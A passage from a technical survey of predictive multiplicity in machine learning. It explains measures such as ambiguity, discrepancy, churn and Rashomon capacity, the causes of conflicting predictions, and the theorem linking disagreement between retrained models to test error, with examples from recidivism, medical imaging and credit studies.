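With A as the reference model, persons 7 to 10 each get the opposite answer from at least one other model, so ambiguity is 40%. Replacing A with any one of the other models changes at most two answers, so discrepancy is 20%. The two measures differ because B would change the answers of persons 8 and 9 and D would change those of persons 8 and 10, but only one model can replace A.

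If C is the reference instead, ambiguity is still 40%. The choice of reference cannot affect ambiguity in a fixed set of yes/no models, because whenever two models disagree about a person, one of them also disagrees with the reference. But discrepancy doubles to 40%, since D disagrees with C on all four people. Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, avoid this dependence by taking the largest churn between any two models in the set, which here is 40% whichever model the developer deployed.

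Both measures describe the worst case. Ambiguity counts person 7, on whom four of the five models agree, the same way as person 8, on whom they split three to two. It would also count a person if only one model in a thousand disagreed. This is reasonable for identifying who could contest a decision. Marx and colleagues propose that the people ambiguity counts should be able to challenge their predictions and have a say in which model the developer selects. An average measure is better for estimating the effect of retraining, but it requires a probability for each model, which a Rashomon set does not provide.

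The distinction matters most when researchers calculate ambiguity from a sample of retrained models, because a larger sample finds more conflicts. For an input with p = 0.95, the chance of finding any conflict is 23% with five models and over 99% with a hundred, but the chance that two models disagree on it is 9.5% regardless of the sample size. Ambiguity figures from samples of different sizes are therefore not comparable, and researchers who report ambiguity should state how many models they trained.

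### What accuracy implies about disagreement

If two models give different answers to the same input, at least one of them is wrong, so churn cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, state this limit for any number of possible outputs.

Discrepancy is at most ε plus twice the reference model's error rate. Marx and colleagues prove this geometrically. They treat the correct answers, the reference model's answers and the answers of a rival from the Rashomon set as three points, and measure the distance between two points as the share of answers that differ. Each model's distance from the correct answers is therefore its error rate, and the distance between the two models is at most the sum of their error rates. The rival's error rate is at most the reference model's plus ε.

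Accuracy also sets a lower limit on churn, because two models with different error rates must disagree on a share of inputs at least as large as the difference. For yes/no outputs, churn equals the sum of the error rates minus twice the share of inputs that both models get wrong. Watson-Daniels and colleagues (2024) give the example of an old model with 90% accuracy and a new one with 91%. Out of 1,000 inputs, the old model gets 100 wrong and the new one 90. If the new model's errors are all among the old model's, they differ on only 10 inputs, or 1%, all of them improvements. If they have no errors in common, they differ on 190 inputs, or 19%. If the errors were independent, churn would be about 17%.

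In the five-model example, the limit on discrepancy with a tolerance of zero is 40%, and C and D reach it because they share no errors. Real models usually stay well below the limit. For the best linear classifier on the COMPAS rearrest data, with a training error of 32.7% and a tolerance of one point, the limit is 66.4%, but the exact search found a discrepancy of 17%. Bhojanapalli and colleagues retrained an image network that was about 91.7% accurate on CIFAR-10, so the limit was about 16.7%, and they measured churn of 8.0%. In three sets of image experiments, they found that networks disagreed more on images they misclassified, but still disagreed on some they got right.

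### Scores instead of yes/no answers

The measures so far use only the models' final answers, so they hide some differences between models and exaggerate others. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) constructs an example in which two models with almost equal performance give the same yes/no answer for every point but very different risk estimates. For one point, the first model estimates a risk of 9.3% and the second estimates 40.0%.

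Suppose that models A to E in the five-model example score person 8 at 0.45, 0.55, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.48, and person 10 at 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.10 and 0.90. With a threshold of 0.5, these scores produce the answers in the table. The viable prediction range, which runs from the lowest to the highest score that any good model gives a person, is 0.40 to 0.60 for person 8 and 0.10 to 0.90 for person 10. Person 8's prediction is more arbitrary when measured by self-consistency, but person 10's is more arbitrary when measured by the range of scores, because model D scores person 10 far lower than the other models do.

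Watson-Daniels and colleagues also define ambiguity and discrepancy for scores. A prediction counts as conflicting if its score differs from the reference model's by at least a chosen amount, δ. With model A as the reference and δ at 0.2, person 10 is ambiguous but person 8 is not, because no model's score for person 8 differs from A's by more than 0.15. The right value for δ depends on the application.

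To find the range of scores one person could receive, they chose a target score and trained the most accurate model that gave the person at least that score, or at most that score if the target was below the reference model's estimate. The target was attainable if that model's performance was within ε of the reference model's. They repeated this for a grid of targets from 0.01 to 0.99. The method works for linear models with a suitable training loss, for which a computer can find the best model under each constraint. A coarse grid may give a range narrower than the true one.

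These are their results for three datasets, with a 1% tolerance on the training loss and δ set to 20 percentage points.

| Task | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Apnea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest (COMPAS) | 51.4% | 5.4% |

For almost every apnea patient, at least one good model would change the estimated risk by 20 points or more, but no single model would do so for more than 1.2% of patients. On these figures, a hospital has little to worry about when replacing one model with another, but the data don't determine individual patients' risks well enough for them to put much trust in their estimates. Ambiguity can also differ widely between groups. In the rearrest task, it was 98% for Hispanic people, 49% for white people and 39% for African Americans.

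*Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) reduces the good models' scores for one person to a single number. It gives each model a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and finds the central score with the smallest weighted average distance to the models' scores. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. C is the largest value, in bits, that this average distance can reach under any choice of weights. Rashomon capacity is 2 to the power C.

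For person 10, putting half the weight on the score of 0.10 and half on 0.90 maximises the distance, so the centre is 0.5. Each score is 0.53 bits from the centre, which gives a Rashomon capacity of 1.44. For person 8, the extreme scores of 0.40 and 0.60 are only 0.03 bits from the centre, and the capacity is 1.02. The scores in between get no weight. Hsu and Calmon prove that with c possible outputs, at most c models determine the capacity, however many models the set contains. A developer could therefore show an applicant the two models that disagree most instead of the whole set.

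C is the channel capacity from information theory. Suppose someone picks a good model at random and then draws a "yes" or "no", using that model's score as the probability of "yes". C is the most you could learn from this answer about which model they picked. If all the models give the same score, you learn nothing from the answer and the Rashomon capacity is 1. If one model is certain of "yes" and another is certain of "no", you can tell from the answer which of the two they picked, and the Rashomon capacity is 2.

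Hsu and Calmon require any measure of this kind to range from 1 to the number of possible outputs. It must equal 1 only when every good model gives the same score, and reach its maximum only when each output is certain under some good model. Adding a model to the set must never lower it. Because of the last requirement, Rashomon capacity is a worst-case measure like ambiguity. If D were one model in a thousand, person 10's capacity would still be 1.44.

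Hsu and Calmon, who proposed Rashomon capacity, argue that thresholds can make models seem to conflict more than they do. Two models that score someone at 0.49 and 0.51 give opposite answers, but their Rashomon capacity is only 1.0002, where 1 means the scores are identical. The capacity is the better description for a doctor who reads the score as one piece of evidence. It is less useful to a loan applicant whose lender approves everyone above 0.5, since the choice of model still decides the outcome. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found in 2022 that on the breast cancer data, every case with an estimated risk between 45% and 55% was ambiguous at one of their settings. They see no reason to treat such cases as less serious, because how serious they are depends on which risk levels trigger a decision. I agree, and I think a study of automatic decisions should report disagreement in the answers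 even if it also reports disagreement in the scores.

Churn can also be measured on scores. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* uses the average absolute difference between two retrained models' predictions. Bhojanapalli and colleagues define surrogate churn, which divides each model's probabilities by its largest one, raises the results to a power α, and takes half the sum of the absolute differences. At α = 1, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 give a surrogate churn of about 0.04. As α grows, the measure approaches ordinary churn, which is 1 in this example. On CIFAR-10, surrogate churn was 9.2% at α = 1, compared with ordinary churn of 8.0%. If the disagreement had come mostly from near-ties, surrogate churn would have been much lower, so the networks' probabilities really did differ between runs.

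### How many models to train

Estimating p(x) for one person from m models is like estimating a coin's bias from m tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent trials, shows that the chance of the estimate being off by more than η is at most 2e^(−2mη²). By this bound, 185 models are enough to estimate p(x) to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

Each new model gives an answer for every person, so the researcher can use the same models for the whole test set. With more people, though, there are more estimates and so more chances for one of them to be far off. Multiplying the failure probability by the number of people k and solving for m gives ln(2k/0.05)/(2η²). For all the estimates to be within 0.1 at once with at least 95% probability, the researcher needs 530 models for 1,000 people and 876 for a million. Kulynych and colleagues proved a result of this kind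 for their disagreement measure, where the number of retrainings grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) has a similar result for the variance of scores.

The guarantees from these formulas hold for any value of p, so fewer models often suffice, especially for people on whom nearly all the models agree. Cooper and colleagues cite Efron and Tibshirani, who recommend 50 to 200 bootstrap resamples. Training a model on each resample is practical for small tabular models but rarely for large neural networks.

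A substitute measure that does not need a large pool of models takes less computation. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) calculates a consistency score for each input from one ensemble, a set of models whose outputs are combined. It then checks this score against multiplicity measures from a much larger pool. Inputs with low consistency tended to have high multiplicity, and of the scores compared, this one was among the two that correlated best with every multiplicity measure. These are rank correlations, so they show only that the score puts inputs in roughly the right order. The score could help a developer choose which cases to examine more closely, but telling someone how often retraining would change their answer still requires an estimate of p(x).

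### Putting an interval on the estimate

For one person, the interval should come from the count of "yes" answers. Two of the five models output "yes" on person 8, so the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval for p is 5% to 85%. Over that interval, the probability of disagreement, 2p(1−p), ranges from 0.10 to 0.50. Five models are therefore enough to show that the recipe can return either answer for person 8, but not whether disagreement is rare or common. If 40 of 100 models had output "yes", the interval for p would be about 30% to 50%, and the interval for the probability of disagreement would be 0.42 to 0.50.

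The uncertainty in churn measured on a test set comes from both the sample of test inputs and the sample of trained models. If two given models disagree on 20% of 1,000 test inputs, the 95% confidence interval is about 2.5 points either way, but it describes only those two models. An estimate for the training recipe also has to account for variation between training runs. The ten pairs that can be formed from five models are not independent, because each model appears in four of them. One simple solution is to divide 100 models into 50 pairs that share no model and calculate the standard error from the 50 churn values.

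Cooper and colleagues repeat the procedure on ten splits of the data into training and test sets, with 101 models for each, and report very narrow intervals. The splits reuse the same records, so the intervals probably understate how much the results would vary with new data.

None of this works well for ambiguity and discrepancy, which depend on the most extreme model. Resampling the same models can't reveal models missing from the sample, so a value computed from a sample is only a lower limit on the value for the recipe. An exact search, where possible, gives both lower and upper limits.

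### Anticipating churn before an update

Before training a new version of a model, a developer may want to know how much churn it will cause. Watson-Daniels and colleagues (2024) tested whether disagreement among retrained copies of the current model helps predict this. Using two lending datasets and one census dataset, they imitated a large update by training the old model on a random half of the data and the new one on all of it. For a small update, they trained the old model on 95% of the data. They then checked how many of the inputs whose answer changed were already ambiguous, meaning that retrained models within the tolerance disagreed on them.

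| Dataset | Ambiguity | Churn, large update | Changed inputs already ambiguous | Churn, small update | Changed inputs already ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 4.7% | 5.8% | 58% | 2.8% | 73% |
| Credit | 5.3% | 5.0% | 47% | 2.9% | 85% |
| Mortgages | 2.1% | 4.2% | 68% | 0.7% | 78% |

For small updates, ambiguity was a good predictor of which answers would change. On the census data, fewer than 5% of inputs were ambiguous, but they included 73% of those whose answer later changed. Roughly two in five of the ambiguous inputs got a different answer after the update. For large updates, between a third and a half of the changes were on inputs that the retrained models had agreed on, presumably because the new data changed the models in ways that a new seed doesn't.

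Watson-Daniels and colleagues report that ambiguity tends to be slightly larger than churn. But for these standard networks, churn from the large update was higher than ambiguity on two of the three datasets, so the current model's ambiguity is not a reliable upper limit on future churn.

They repeated the experiment with a network designed to be less confident on inputs far from its training data. Its accuracy was almost the same, but many more of the inputs were ambiguous (10% to 14%). These inputs accounted for 81% to 91% of the predictions that changed after a small update and 44% to 67% after a large one. The network's uncertainty estimates helped identify its own unstable predictions but not the standard network's. The inputs on which models disagree therefore depend on the kind of model as well as the data.

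Their bound applies to any pair of good models, one for the old data and one for the new. The expected churn, in a smoothed form that gives partial weight to scores near the threshold, is at most β√(πn)/γ + 2ε. Here n is the number of training examples, γ is the width of the zone near the threshold, and β is the most that replacing one training example can change any score. The bound is informative only if β is very small. With 10,000 examples, γ at 0.1 and β at 1/10,000, the first term alone is about 18%, which is more churn than they measured in any of the experiments above. The bound does show that churn can be controlled by using a training method that does not depend much on any one example.

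They also prove that swapping the current model for another from the same randomised recipe does not change the expected churn. Both models are draws from the same distribution, so before anyone inspects them neither is more likely to match the next version. After inspection, one may still turn out to be closer to a given successor.

### Forecasts that unfold over time

Many models predict a series of values instead of one answer, such as electricity demand for each hour of the next day. Albini and colleagues show that the simplest extension of the measures, which compares the models separately at each point in the series, misses important differences. Suppose one model forecasts 10 today and 12 tomorrow, while one rival forecasts 12 and 14 and another forecasts 12 and 10. Both rivals differ from the original model by two units each day, so measuring each day separately cannot distinguish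 them, even though the first rival predicts a rise, like the original model, and the second predicts a fall.

Albini and colleagues therefore compare whole trajectories, with separate distances for size, direction, volatility, shape and the timing of peaks, among others. The direction distance is the share of steps on which one forecast rises and the other falls. They trained 19 kinds of neural network on 11 datasets, with ten seeds and several settings each, and kept every model whose validation error was within 5% of the best.

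The average gap between two forecasts predicted the difference in their size almost perfectly, because the two are nearly the same quantity. It was a poor predictor of differences in direction, shape or timing. The trajectories compared included forecasts, revisions to earlier forecasts, and errors. The average rank correlation between the gap and these other differences was 0.09 to 0.16 for the trajectories where it was weakest, and 0.26 to 0.47 where it was strongest.

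The differences can affect decisions. Of 332 good models of electricity demand in Queensland, 165 predicted that demand would peak the same evening and 167 the following morning. Of 173 models of the price of Bitcoin, 75 forecast a rise over the next week and 98 a fall. The Bitcoin result is unsurprising, since the price is hard to predict. The electricity result is more useful because demand follows regular daily patterns and a grid operator has to schedule power stations for one peak or the other.

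Worst-case and average measures also differ for forecasts. On average across the datasets, at least one good model predicted an increase while another predicted a decrease on 80% of the steps, but on a typical step only about 20% of the models went against the majority. The 80% figure comes from pools that can contain hundreds of models and would probably be lower with fewer. Albini and colleagues also prove that a limit on average error controls individual forecasts less as the forecasts reach further ahead. The largest gap it allows between two good models at any single step grows with the square root of the number of steps if the loss is squared error, and in direct proportion to the number of steps if it is absolute error.

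## Finding out why some inputs get conflicting predictions

Measures such as p(x), the share of retrained models that output "yes" on an input, show where models conflict but not why. A developer who wants fewer conflicts needs to know the cause, because different causes have different remedies and some have none.

Retraining changes a model's score for an input, but the prediction changes only if the score crosses the threshold. How often models conflict on an input depends on how far its average score is from the threshold and how much its scores vary between runs. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the probability p(x) that a retrained model's score exceeds the threshold is about Φ((m − t)/σ), where m is the average score, t the threshold, σ the standard deviation of the scores and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a loan applicant's average score is 0.55 and the threshold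 is 0.5. Two retrained models disagree about this applicant 1% of the time if the standard deviation is 0.02, and 43% of the time if it is 0.10. An applicant who averages 0.80 would get the same prediction almost every time, even with the larger standard deviation.

The usual suspects act through one or both of these quantities.

| Cause | Sign | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Score near the threshold | The models' scores lie close together but on both sides of the threshold | More informative features, which may move the score away |
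| Noisy labels | People with near-identical records have different outcomes, however much data the developer adds | More informative features |
| Few similar training examples | Scores vary widely between bootstrap resamples, and less so once the data include more such cases | More examples of that kind |
| Model too weak for the task | A more flexible model is more accurate on these inputs, and its retrained copies agree more | The more flexible model |
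| Models use features differently | Good models give the same feature very different weights, and this input's features point in opposite directions | Better features, or constraints that rule out some weightings |

An input can show several signs at once, so the most reliable way to find the cause is to change one thing, retrain, and see whether the conflicts go away. Four times as much data halves the standard deviation of a simple estimate such as an average. If scores behaved the same way, the applicant at 0.55 with a spread of 0.10 would get conflicting answers 27% of the time instead of 43%. An applicant whose average score stays exactly at the threshold would still get conflicting answers 50% of the time with any amount of data, although fewer applicants would be close enough to the threshold to be affected.

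### The 2026 recidivism study

Singh and Castillo examined conflicting predictions near the threshold in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*. They studied RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend. They built a dataset of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, and counted a person as reoffending if they returned to prison to serve a sentence for a crime committed within five years of release. They wrote a program to label the releases according to the legal rules, and corrected it until its labels matched those of researchers at the Catalan justice department. They tested their models on the 1,881 people released in 2019.

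The models added up whole-number points for 43 features, such as age at the start of criminal activity and level of education. No weight could be negative, so an adverse feature never lowered anyone's score. Singh and Castillo ran a solver from ten seeds to find accurate models. Then, among models within 0.01 of each one's training error, they looked for those with the smallest differences in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. This gave a pool of 78 models.

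On average, two models from the pool made the same prediction for 91% of the people in the test set. All 78 models agreed on about 70% of people, and most of the remaining people had scores near the threshold. Yet the models gave the features very different weights. So models can use features differently and still make the same prediction, probably because a model that gives one feature fewer points can make up for it with related features.

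Singh and Castillo's models could have disagreed much more often at the same accuracy, but they mostly made the same errors. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. The total over all people is largest when the errors are spread evenly, and Singh and Castillo use this to set a lower limit on average agreement. Their initial models were wrong about 35% of the people in the test set, and 78 models with that error rate could agree as little as 54% of the time.

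Some of the 70% might get a different prediction from a model outside this pool. Singh and Castillo suggest that the sign constraints and the search for similar error rates may have excluded models that disagree. Unlike Marx and colleagues in 2020, they also did not search for a good model that would reverse each person's prediction.

### Noise, missing data and weak models

*Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi, 2021) separates errors due to noise from errors due to too little data or too simple a model. It illustrates this with two classifiers on synthetic data with two features. Each is right on 80% of the points, but they disagree on 29%. Some points lie among points with the opposite label, and both classifiers get these wrong because of noise. Other errors fall between the two decision boundaries, where the classifiers disagree. More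 data or a more flexible model could show where the boundary should run.

Ali and colleagues argue that if the models are flexible enough for the task, any errors where all good models agree must come from noise. Errors that more knowledge could fix would then occur where the models conflict, possibly alongside some noise. This argument depends on the models being flexible enough. Bhupatiraju's configurations, for example, agreed almost unanimously on the fates of simulated cells that had no separate fates. A shared error is evidence of noise only if more flexible models, built on different assumptions, also make it.

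Noise also depends on which features the data contain. More records of the same kind would not distinguish two released prisoners with identical features, but a new feature might, such as whether each had a job to go to. If it did, what looked like noise would become predictable. In the Catalan data, models using 43 features were still wrong about a third of people, and more records with the same features would probably not change that much.

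### The chance draw of labels

Each person in the training data has one recorded outcome. A borrower with a 30% chance of default either defaulted or did not. If the same borrowers could live through the same years again, different ones would default, and a model trained on the new outcomes would be different. *Observational Multiplicity* (George, Needell and Ustun, 2025) uses "regret" for the uncertainty that comes from training on a single draw of the labels. To estimate it, a researcher can treat a fitted model's probabilities as the true ones, draw new labels from them, retrain on each new set, and measure how much the predictions vary. Regret never falls to zero, because one outcome per person is not enough to determine that person's probability.

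*Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (Cavus, 2026) splits this variation into two parts, leaf regret and structural regret. A decision tree sorts people into groups called leaves, and a person's predicted probability is the share of positive labels in their leaf. Leaf regret is the variance of this share when the labels are redrawn, which is p*(1 − p*)/n for a leaf with n training examples and a true probability of p*. If borrowers in a leaf have a 20% chance of default, the standard deviation is 8 percentage points with 25 borrowers and 4 points with 100. Structural regret is the variation that arises because redrawn labels can also make the algorithm choose different splits, so that the person lands in a different leaf.

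To test the decomposition, Cavus fitted a logistic regression to each of three financial datasets and treated its predicted probabilities as the true ones. Cavus then drew 200 sets of labels from those probabilities and grew trees on each set. The sum of the decomposition's two parts closely matched the simulated variance.

| Dataset | Leaf regret | Structural regret | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default, Taiwan | 0.000096 | 0.001473 | 15 |
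| Bank marketing | 0.000120 | 0.001520 | 13 |
| Home equity loans | 0.001511 | 0.010521 | 7 |

For the home equity loans, these variances correspond to standard deviations of about 4 points within a leaf and 10 points from changes in the tree's shape.

Cavus defines structural regret as the variance of the prediction over random trees. That variance already includes the noise within leaves, so adding the two parts counts the noise twice. The parts add up to the total only if structural regret is the variance between the average predictions of different tree shapes. If the structural figures in the table include the noise within leaves, subtracting it lowers the ratios to about 14, 12 and 6. Changes in the tree's shape still account for most of the variation, so the conclusion holds.

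Because the instability lies mainly in the splits, Cavus recommends pruning, stronger regularisation or averaging many trees. These methods make the model less sensitive to chance variation in the training labels, but they don't make the borrower's own outcome any less uncertain. Requiring more examples per leaf reduces leaf regret, but in Cavus's experiments it also made the probability estimates worse, because larger leaves mix different people together.

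### The 2025 medical study

It is harder to predict whether a larger model reduces disagreement. A larger model can express rules that a smaller one cannot, but its retrained copies can also differ in more ways. Black, Raghavan and Barocas argued in 2022 that disagreement should rise if accuracy comes from added complexity, and so added variance. Lockfisch and colleagues tested this on medical images.

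The study covered five tasks: identifying organs in abdominal CT scans, types of blood cell, tumours in breast ultrasound, disease in retinal scans, and five findings in chest X-rays. It used four pretrained architectures (ConvNeXt, EfficientNet, GC ViT and ResNet50). The 50 copies of each combination of task and architecture differed only in the initial weights of the last layer. Even so, every combination had some images with conflicting predictions, from 1.2% of blood cell images with ConvNeXt to 50% of breast ultrasound images with EfficientNet.

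To test the effect of model capacity, the researchers compared 50 copies of a small EfficientNet (5.3 million parameters) with 50 copies of a larger one (19.5 million). In the table, an image is stable if all 50 copies of a model give it the same answer.

| Task | Training images | Accuracy, small | Accuracy, large | Change in share of stable images | Images that became stable or unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
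| Blood cells | 11,959 | 99.0% | 99.1% | −0.6 points | 1.9% |
| Abdominal CT | 34,561 | 95.2% | 95.9% | −0.6 points | 5.4% |
| Retinal scans | 97,477 | 86.7% | 91.1% | +9.9 points | 14.3% |
| Chest X-rays | 223,414 | 83.0% | 82.8% | +0.1 points | 5.2% |
| Breast ultrasound | 546 | 84.7% | 89.1% | +12.8 points | 30.8% |

The larger network reduced disagreement on the two tasks where it was clearly more accurate, and made little overall difference on the rest. Lockfisch and colleagues conclude that capacity affects disagreement mainly through accuracy. That seems right for these networks, although the evidence comes from one family of architectures and the breast ultrasound test set has only 156 images. On chest X-rays the share of stable images hardly changed, but the last column shows that about one image in twenty switched between stable and unstable, with changes in both directions.

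Some images that every small copy got wrong received mixed answers from the larger copies. These errors could not have been pure noise. The larger copies' disagreement helps a developer find them, because comparing copies alone cannot reveal an error that all 50 share.

The amount of training data does not fully explain which tasks were unstable, because the difficulty of the task also matters. Breast ultrasound had the fewest images and was the least stable, but models disagreed much more on the retinal scans than on the blood cells, even though the retinal scans had eight times as many training images.

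Some of the disagreement may also come from copies that really are worse. Lockfisch and colleagues ran McNemar's test, which is more sensitive than their confidence intervals because it compares two models on the same images. On the CT test images, only 12% of the other ConvNeXt copies were statistically indistinguishable from the best copy. This result overstates how many copies were worse, because the best of 50 copies is ahead partly by luck, but it suggests that the copies were not all equally good.

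Lockfisch and colleagues then combined copies into groups of two, five or ten, and let a group answer only if all its members agreed. Larger groups answered fewer images but were right more often when they answered. With ResNet50, two single networks agreed on 95.9% of CT images and 94.6% of retinal scans. When a group of ten answered, a second group gave the same answer 97.5% of the time on CT images and 96.2% on retinal scans. On breast ultrasound, the figure fell from 90.0% for single networks to 87.9% for groups of ten. When the second group didn't give the same answer, it had probably declined to answer in most cases, because unanimous groups of ten should rarely contradict each other. If the copies are evenly split on an image, a group of ten is unanimous only once in 512 draws on average.

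On the chest X-rays, the groups of networks agreed with one another more than single networks did, but they kept making the same errors. Combining copies removes random variation from the predictions but not any bias the copies share.

### When disagreement equals error

Lockfisch and colleagues prove that, under one condition, two retrained models disagree exactly as often as a single model errs. If this held generally, developers could train a model twice and use the disagreement rate to estimate its error on new data without labeling that data.

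The condition, called calibration, is that the models' vote shares match the true label frequencies. Take 100 inputs on which 70% of retrained models output "yes". If the votes are calibrated, 70 of these inputs are truly "yes" and 30 are "no". On average, a randomly chosen model wrongly outputs "no" on 30% of the 70 and "yes" on 70% of the 30, making 21 + 21 = 42 errors. Two randomly chosen models disagree on each input with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so on average they also disagree on 42 of the 100. For a group of inputs with any vote share p, both rates equal 2p(1 − p). Averaging over all the groups shows that expected disagreement equals expected test error.

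Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues proved this in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021) for any kind of model, any number of outputs and any source of randomness in training. They also proved that if the votes are imperfectly calibrated, disagreement and error differ by at most the calibration error, a weighted average of the gaps between vote shares and label frequencies.

The equality holds for groups of inputs but not for each input. In the example, every input has a 42% chance of disagreement, but a randomly chosen model has a 30% chance of being wrong on an input whose true label is "yes" and a 70% chance on one whose true label is "no". A developer therefore can't use the theorem to find out whether a particular person's prediction is wrong.

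Recipes A and B, the two invented recipes with 80% accuracy on 1,000 cases, show how the condition can hold or fail. It holds for recipe B, which guesses on 400 cases and so has a disagreement rate of 20%, the same as its error rate. It fails for recipe A, which has the same error rate but no disagreement, because its models vote unanimously even where they are wrong. The condition can also fail because the votes are too cautious. If a recipe were equally likely to return any of the four classifiers with 75% accuracy, two runs would disagree on 37.5% of points, though each run errs on only 25%. Only three quarters of the models would answer "yes" on points where the answer is always "yes".

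Calibrated votes are not always desirable. Suppose 60% of the people in some group reoffend, and the features don't distinguish them from the rest. If the votes are calibrated, 60% of the models predict that a given member will reoffend, and each model errs 48% of the time. If all the models predicted reoffending, they would err only 40% of the time and never disagree. The equality between disagreement and error therefore fails for a recipe that finds the best rule for noisy outcomes. It fits recipes whose models reproduce the randomness of the labels, as networks that memorise their training data may do.

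*It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) restates the result in terms of bias and variance. If each prediction is a vector with a 1 for the chosen output and 0s elsewhere, disagreement equals the variance, and test error equals half the total squared error. That total is squared bias (including label noise) plus variance, so disagreement equals test error only if squared bias equals variance on average.

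### Testing the equality

Nakkiran and Bansal observed in 2020 that two networks trained on separate datasets disagree about as often as each one is wrong. Jiang and colleagues found nearly as much disagreement between networks trained on the same data, though they had expected much less. In one experiment they trained 100 image networks per setting on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10.

| What differed between runs | Test error | Disagreement |
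|---|---|---|
| Training data and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of examples only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

When the data differed, the votes were better calibrated and the gap was smaller, as the theorem predicts. The result also fits earlier figures from Bhojanapalli and colleagues, who measured 8.0% churn for a CIFAR-10 network with an error rate of about 8.3%.

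The theorem does not explain why two models were usually enough. It concerns averages over many training runs, and the votes of only two models are poorly calibrated because a class's share of them can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Jiang and colleagues infer that disagreement varies little from one pair of models to the next, at least in these experiments.

They also tested networks on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Each network was pretrained on general photographs, trained on one style and tested on the others. The equality held roughly for most combinations, but not when networks were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

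These failures are a problem for the main proposed use, estimating error on unfamiliar data. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, reproduced the work and showed that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when a developer would most want a reliable estimate of error. Checking calibration on new data also requires labels, and a developer who has labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this point, though they think it may be safe to assume calibration when the new data resemble the training data.

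*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) gives a shorter proof of the theorem and a further reason for caution. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On two ordinary test sets, accuracy varied between runs about as much as it would if each network's errors on different images were independent chance events. On test sets drawn from a different distribution, accuracy varied more, so some networks really were better than others there. A single pair of networks is therefore a less reliable guide to the average on those test sets.

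The medical study provides another test, since Lockfisch and colleagues report both error and agreement for their networks. These are the ResNet50 figures.

| Task | Average test error | Disagreement between two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Abdominal CT | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Retinal scans | 11.7% | 5.4% |
| Breast ultrasound | 16.1% | 10.0% |
| Chest X-rays | at least 16.8% | 3.3% |

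Disagreement was always lower than the error rate, and on the chest X-rays it was about a fifth as high. The networks started with the same weights in every layer except the last, and the X-ray networks made only one pass through the training data, so they had little opportunity to diverge. The researchers also replaced uncertain labels in the X-ray training data with a fixed "yes" or "no" for each finding, which may have taught every network the same errors. The gap was similar in the recidivism study, where average disagreement in the pool was 9% and the models from which the search began had an error rate of about 35%.

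The equality is thus a reasonable approximation for networks trained from scratch until they fit their training data almost perfectly, but a poor one for pretrained networks or simple models of noisy outcomes. A weaker rule always holds. Two models' average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate, because they can't disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. If two models disagree on 30% of cases, their average error rate is at least 15%, but models that always agree may still be wrong on many cases.

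### Confidence scores and calibration

Checking a model's confidence avoids the expense of retraining, but it gives only partial evidence of which answers are unstable. For a yes/no question, confidence is the score or one minus the score, whichever is higher. A score close to the threshold is a warning, but it measures only the distance m − t in the formula above, not the spread σ. A score of 0.8 could come from a recipe that returns 0.8 every time or from one that returns anything between 0.3 and 0.9. Single neural networks also tend to be overconfident, as Jiang and colleagues note, whereas averages of several networks are usually better calibrated.

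Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, compared confidence with disagreement on nine public credit datasets with between 1,000 and 251,503 records. For each dataset, an automated tool trained up to 20 models, including boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. Cavus kept those whose AUC was within 5% of the best model's. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For each person, he then measured the share of the other models whose prediction differed from the best model's.

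The models almost never disagreed when average confidence exceeded 0.9, but near the threshold 50% to 80% of them contradicted the best model. Disagreement was also higher for people with the less common outcome (13.8%) than for the others (6.2%). The 2020 recidivism study instead compared racial groups, whose predictions also conflicted at different rates.

This is good evidence that conflicts concentrate near the threshold, but it does not show that one model's confidence can replace retraining. The study averaged confidence over all the models it kept, and a developer who has trained them all can count the disagreements directly. One extra retrained model has been better than entropy at predicting which answers will flip. Entropy measures how evenly a single model spreads its probability over the possible answers.

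Calibration can also adjust a single model's scores, using a correction learned on held-out cases, so that about 30% of the people who score 0.3 have the outcome. This can reduce conflicts if models rank people similarly but use different scales. For example, if one model scores a group of applicants at 0.45, another scores the same group at 0.55, and 52% of them default, calibration moves both scores to about 0.52, so the models agree.

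Cavus tried three calibration methods on every model. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, beta calibration fits a more flexible curve, and isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. Overall, they reduced disagreement from 13.8% to between 8.4% and 9.8% for people with the less common outcome, and from 6.2% to about 2% for the rest. The improvement came from five datasets where the original scores were poorly calibrated.

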